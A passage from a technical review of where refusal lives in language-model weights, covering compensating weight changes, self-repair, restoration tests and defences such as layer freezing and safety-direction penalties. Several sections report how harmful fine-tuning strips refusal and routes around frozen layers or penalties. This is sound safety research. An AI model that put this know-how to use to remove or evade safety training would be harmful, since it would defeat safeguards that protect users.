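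- If many different sets of changes would do equally well, the map can make one of them look special. Applying DARE twice to the same update, with 90 per cent dropped each time, can give two models that perform equally well but share only about a tenth of their largest 1 per cent of changes.

Arora and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of the weights account for refusal. They chose those weights by their effect, and the change to each one may be small, so the finding does not settle whether many small changes matter more than the few largest.

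The choice of weights seems to matter for refusal, even when their number is fixed. *SafeEvo* (2026) trained only the weights in a previously identified refusal circuit in one version of each model, and the same number of randomly chosen weights in another. In a Llama model, harmful requests succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time after circuit training and 20.3 per cent after training on random weights. The difference was smaller in a Qwen and a Mistral model but in the same direction. This makes it less likely that any large collection of small changes would be enough, although the comparison concerns which weights to train, not how far they moved.

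For an existing model, one can estimate how well the small changes agree from the products of weight change and gradient:

agreement = |Σ Δᵢgᵢ| / Σ |Δᵢgᵢ|

The value is 1 if every change pushes the margin the same way, and typically about 0.01 for 10,000 equal effects with random signs. Computing it separately for the largest 1 per cent of changes and for the other 99 per cent would show whether the small changes could plausibly add up. The estimate ignores interactions, so it would then be necessary to restore each group in turn and measure the margin.

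## How do compensating changes mislead size rankings and single ablations?

Two large weight changes can cancel each other, so a ranking by size may put both at the top even though they have almost no effect together. Ablating one change at a time can also mislead, because it leaves the other in place with nothing to cancel it.

Compensation can arise in several ways. Parts of the same update may offset each other. Later training may restore a behaviour by changing other weights, without undoing the change that removed it. Components with unchanged weights may also alter their output while the model runs, which researchers call self-repair. Comparing two checkpoints cannot reveal self-repair because it does not change the weights.

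### Changes that cancel each other

Suppose a model's refusal margin on some prompt is 0.4 before fine-tuning. The update has three parts: A lowers the margin by 2.0, B raises it by 1.9, and C lowers it by 0.5. The margin ends at −0.2, so the model complies. If the effects simply add up, restoring the old weights gives these results:

| Parts restored | Margin | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | Complies |
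| A | 1.8 | Refuses |
| B | −2.1 | Complies |
| C | 0.3 | Refuses |
| A and B | −0.1 | Complies |
| A, B and C | 0.4 | Refuses |

Fine-tuning lowered the margin by 0.6. C accounts for 0.5 of that drop, and A and B together account for only 0.1. Yet restoring A raises the margin far more than restoring B or C, which can make A look like the main cause. Restoring A brings refusal back, but that does not explain why the model lost it.

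A size ranking also puts A and B above C. If the margin is equally sensitive to all the weights involved, A and B together hold 97 per cent of the update energy and C holds 3 per cent. Transplanting A alone into the earlier model doesn't correct the mistake either, because it lowers the margin to −1.6, a much larger drop than C produces. Transplanting A and B together leaves the margin at 0.3.

However, the restoration effects are 333 per cent of the total fall in the margin for A, −317 per cent for B and 83 per cent for C. A value far above 100 per cent suggests that something else in the update pushes the other way. The model with A restored also differs from the original, with a margin of 1.8 instead of 0.4. If its margin is higher on harmless prompts too, it may refuse some that the original answered.

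### Changes that duplicate each other

Restoring one change at a time can also miss causes. If the margin again starts at 0.4 and two changes each lower it by 0.5, it ends at −0.6. Restoring either change alone raises the margin to −0.1, so the model still complies. Restoring both returns it to 0.4, and the model refuses. Counting refusals after each single restoration would miss both effects, although each restoration raises the margin by 0.5.

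Measuring the margin doesn't help if both changes block the same signal. Suppose a signal that adds 1.0 to the margin has to pass through layers 10 and 20, and fine-tuning blocks it in both. The margin is −0.6 whether one layer or both block the signal, so restoring a single layer doesn't change it. The image classifiers from earlier, which tolerated resetting many layers individually but not all of them together, may have this kind of redundancy.

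### A large change with no effect

An update can even change many weights by a large amount and leave the model's output exactly as it was. Write g, u and d for the gate, up and down weights of one MLP neuron, x for its input, and act for the nonlinear function applied to the gate value. The neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

act(g · x) × (u · x) × d

Doubling every weight in u and halving every weight in d leaves the result the same for every prompt, because the up value enters the product without first passing through a nonlinear function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the formula for four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and in all of them only the gate value passes through a nonlinear function.

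Measured by relative norm, the up weights have changed by 100 per cent and the down weights by 50 per cent. Multiplying u by 1,000 and dividing d by 1,000 would also leave the output unchanged, so an update with no effect can be arbitrarily large.

Restoring either half of this update alone makes that half look important. If the neuron adds 0.6 to the margin, restoring only the up weights reduces its contribution to 0.3, and restoring only the down weights increases it to 1.2. The first-order estimate from the old weights is also wrong. It predicts a gain of 0.6 from doubling u and a loss of 0.3 from halving d, for a net gain of 0.3, but the true effect is zero because the interaction between the two changes contributes −0.3.

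Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such an exact pair because the training loss doesn't favor one, but partial compensation may still occur. Restoring a neuron's gate, up and down weights together, as Weight Patching does, guards against partial compensation within that neuron.

### Training that works round an earlier change

Compensating changes can also come from later training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, a weight edit lowered the average refusal rate of five chat models from 90 to 6 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on general instruction data, where they estimate about one example in a thousand contained a refusal. The average refusal rate rose to 61 per cent, ranging from 45 to 86 per cent.

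Fine-tuning undid only about 0.4 per cent of the edit on average across all 20 runs, half of which concerned the length of answers instead of refusal. The edit corresponds to change A in the example above, and fine-tuning added something like change B elsewhere in the weights.

A size map comparing the final model with the original would therefore still show almost all of the edit, even though the model now refuses most of the harmful prompts. Finding a known change in the weights does not show that it still has its old effect.

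The amount of compensation depended on the training. After reinforcement learning on other data, the average refusal rate was only 7 per cent. The researchers suggest that this training rewarded refusal less directly, but they changed both the data and the method, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. They also did not trace how refusal came back, which may have been through an existing route or a new one. Reversing the edit in the fine-tuned models would show how much influence it still had, but the paper reports no such test.

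### Why a correct localization need not be a place to defend

Training can also compensate for limits on which weights can change. In the freezing experiments described earlier, Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, and training on a hundred harmful examples still cut refusal to 1 per cent or less. In the matching runs without freezing, the recovery depth (where copied activations bring refusal back) was layer 15, within the frozen range. With the layers frozen, it moved to layers 27 and 28.

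Part of this shift is unavoidable, because copying activations at a frozen layer changes nothing and the recovery depth therefore has to lie above layer 17. It could have moved to layer 18, however, and it moved about ten layers further. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with other boundaries:

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
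| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Freezing the first six layers did not change the recovery depth. The recovery depth moved far only when the frozen region covered the original depth. Lee and colleagues tested the other five models at one boundary each, and in those models the recovery depth ended up between two and nine layers above the frozen region.

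The original localization was still correct for the one finished update it described, since restoring the layers up to a certain depth would have brought refusal back in that model. But a defence has to deal with every update that the remaining weights allow. Refusal depends on a chain of computations that training can interrupt at many points. Lee and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in original models and found that refusal still depended on it at the final layer. Changes near the output can therefore suppress refusal even if every earlier layer works as before.

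Knowing the depth was still useful when the data held few harmful examples. With five harmful examples, the Llama model refused 91 to 96 per cent of harmful prompts when its lower layers were frozen, but only 16 to 24 per cent when the same number of upper layers were frozen instead. Freezing the lower layers could therefore protect a company whose training data contain a few harmful examples by accident. The protection did not last as the number of harmful examples grew. In mixed data sets of a hundred examples, refusal was 74 to 92 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples were harmful, and 8 to 14 per cent when 15 per cent were.

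### Suppressed shifts that reappear in other layers

A penalty during training can have a similar problem. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on harmless reasoning examples. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3 per cent of harmful requests, up from 10.0 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent.

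For each layer, Zhu and colleagues computed a safety direction, the average difference between the model's activations for a refusal and for a compliant answer. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the activations along that direction, and trained the models again with a penalty on the shift:

loss = task loss + γ × average over the chosen layers of (shift)²

In the smaller model, penalising layers 20 to 26 nearly eliminated the shift there, but the shift in layers 27 to 35 stayed about as large as without the penalty, and the model still fulfilled 18.7 per cent of harmful requests. Penalising only layers 20 and 21 raised the average size of the shift in layers 22 to 26 to 2.8 times its unpenalised value. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought harmful answers back to 10.0 per cent.

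The 7-billion-parameter model didn't compensate in this way at first. Penalising layers 15 to 19 also removed nearly all of the shift in the layers just above, and harmful answers fell to 11.3 per cent. But penalising more layers is not always safer. Extending the penalty to layer 23 raised harmful answers to 19.3 per cent and more than doubled the shift in layer 24.

These are shifts in activations, so they do not show which weights compensated. The size of the shift also did not reliably predict behaviour. The penalty on two layers left larger shifts than the penalty on seven, yet the model gave fewer harmful answers (14.3 per cent against 18.7). Zhu and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of these differences could come from chance variation in training.

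### Self-repair while the model runs

Compensation doesn't require any training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. They then measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the model's preferred next token, not counting its influence on later layers.

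Ablating an attention layer removed its direct effect, but a later attention layer often increased its own, and late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's score lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that switches off components at random during training, which an earlier study had suggested as the cause of such compensation.

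Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and varied a lot between tokens. Ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Two mechanisms can make a single ablation understate a component's direct contribution, even when no other component replaces the lost contribution. In the first, a later component partly cancels an earlier one's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3.

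The other mechanism is normalisation. Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final rescaling enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this alone compensated for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The compensation was especially strong when Rushing and Nanda set a head's output to zero. In the last layer of one small model, zeroing a head could raise the correct token's score even though the head had contributed positively to it.

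A weight change also alters a component's output, so later components can compensate for it in the same way. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using a model with 410 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, and ten of its attention heads helped it retrieve that name. The researchers rounded those heads' weights to 4 bits, deliberately using a poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution to the margin between the two names fell by 1.70, but the margin itself fell by only 0.54.

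A restoration test undoes one component's weight change and holds the other weights fixed, but the activations of other components can still change in ways that compensate. A small effect can therefore accurately reflect what undoing the change does, yet be poor evidence that the component contributes little to refusal. None of these self-repair studies tested refusal, so we don't know how much compensation occurs there.

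### A backup or a standing response?

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that the compensating components in "self-repair" are already active in the intact model, where they counteract a signal. On their account, when an ablation removes that signal, the counteracting effect disappears too. The term "self-repair" suggests instead a backup that switches on when something fails.

To test this, they had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of graded values, or doses, written λ. A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each dose, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct verdict. A straight line described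 most of the results well:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the strength of the response. A component with a negative γ works against the signal. With own = 0.2 and γ = −1, it contributes −0.8 in the normal run and 0.2 when the dose is 0. An ordinary ablation would show its contribution rising by 1.0, so the component would look like a backup even though it followed the same rule at every dose. A true backup's contribution would stay constant at first and change only after the signal dropped below some level.

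Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict two others, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. A smooth curve could fit about as well as a line, but a sudden switch could not easily produce these results.

The evidence is too narrow to show that self-repair in general works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and studied one task at one token. On an older test, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the rule.

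Gupta and colleagues found more mixed results when they ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL. Of the resulting 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from known suppressing heads that suppressed the answer less, which fits the idea of a standing response. Another 0.51 came from the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and the rest came from normalisation. Some of the 0.51 may also come from standing responses, but a full ablation at a single strength cannot show whether it does.

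Self-repair was also weaker in larger models. When an ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, while a 12-billion-parameter model made up for about a quarter. If the same trend holds for refusal, results from small models could exaggerate how much self-repair hides the effects of ablations in larger ones.

### Restoring changes together

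Joint restoration is the most direct remedy. One restores two changes in the same copy of the model and compares the result with restoring each alone. The difference is their interaction:

interaction = joint effect − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

A nonzero interaction means that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The table applies this to the examples above, with every effect measured on the refusal margin. The last column gives Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors.

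| Pair of changes | Effects alone | Joint effect | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, which nearly cancel | +2.0, −1.9 | +0.1 | 0 | +2.0, −1.9 |
| Two changes that each lower the margin by 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Two blocks on one signal | 0, 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Doubled up weights, halved down weights | −0.3, +0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.45, +0.45 |

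The interaction test finds the blocked signal and the rescaled neuron, but it gives zero for A and B because their effects add. Only the joint effect shows that A and B together do very little.

A change's Shapley value is the average amount it moves the margin when all the changes are restored one at a time, taken over every possible order. For the blocked signal, the layer restored first adds nothing and the second adds 1.0, so each layer averages 0.5, which is a clear improvement over two zeros. But Shapley values still assign large, opposite effects to changes that cancel, as the first and last rows show. They split the total effect among the parts the researcher chose, so they can't show that two parts belong together.

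All of these tests are limited by compute. Restoring every pair of matrices takes a lot of it, as described earlier, but a model with 32 layers has only 496 pairs of layers. Exact Shapley values for 32 layers require testing every combination, or about 4.3 billion altered models. Estimating the values by averaging over 200 random layer orders requires about 6,200. Computing the margin on the first token reduces the compute further, because each altered model then processes each prompt once and doesn't have to generate an answer.

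Many of the combinations are also mixtures that no training run would produce, and these can behave oddly, as when transplanting more safety-trained weights lowered refusal. A Shapley value averages over these mixtures along with the informative combinations.

### Graded interventions and controls for self-repair

Instead of restoring a whole change, one can restore a fraction α of it:

W − αΔW_c, with α between 0 and 1

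A straight line suggests that the margin responds in proportion to the change, and a bend suggests a threshold or saturation. In the example with three changes, restoring just over a tenth of A brings refusal back. This suggests that the margin was close to zero and A is large, but it is not evidence that A explains the loss. The line for A is also perfectly straight, so a straight line does not rule out another change that cancels the one being tested. Testing five fractions for each of the 224 matrices takes 1,120 altered models.

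Grading works better when combined with joint tests. In the models where two neurons carried the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both moved the later components more than changing either one alone. At low doses, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers attribute the excess to the part of the signal that one neuron still carries when only the other is held fixed.

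Self-repair needs different controls. Gupta and colleagues fixed the most responsive heads at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate for the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this raised the loss of margin from 0.58 to 0.88. The responses of all the remaining heads had added up to only 0.07, so some heads can compensate strongly even when the net response is small. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation fixed during the test.

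However, holding components fixed shows what a weight change contributes when later components cannot respond, whereas someone who wants to repair a model needs to know what happens when they can. A sensible way to find this out with limited compute is to restore and transplant each layer individually, which takes 64 altered models for a 32-layer model, and then restore each of the 496 pairs. Pairs with large, opposite effects are worth examining further. Any remaining compute can go to larger random groups, because tests that restore only one or two layers would miss a signal blocked in three.
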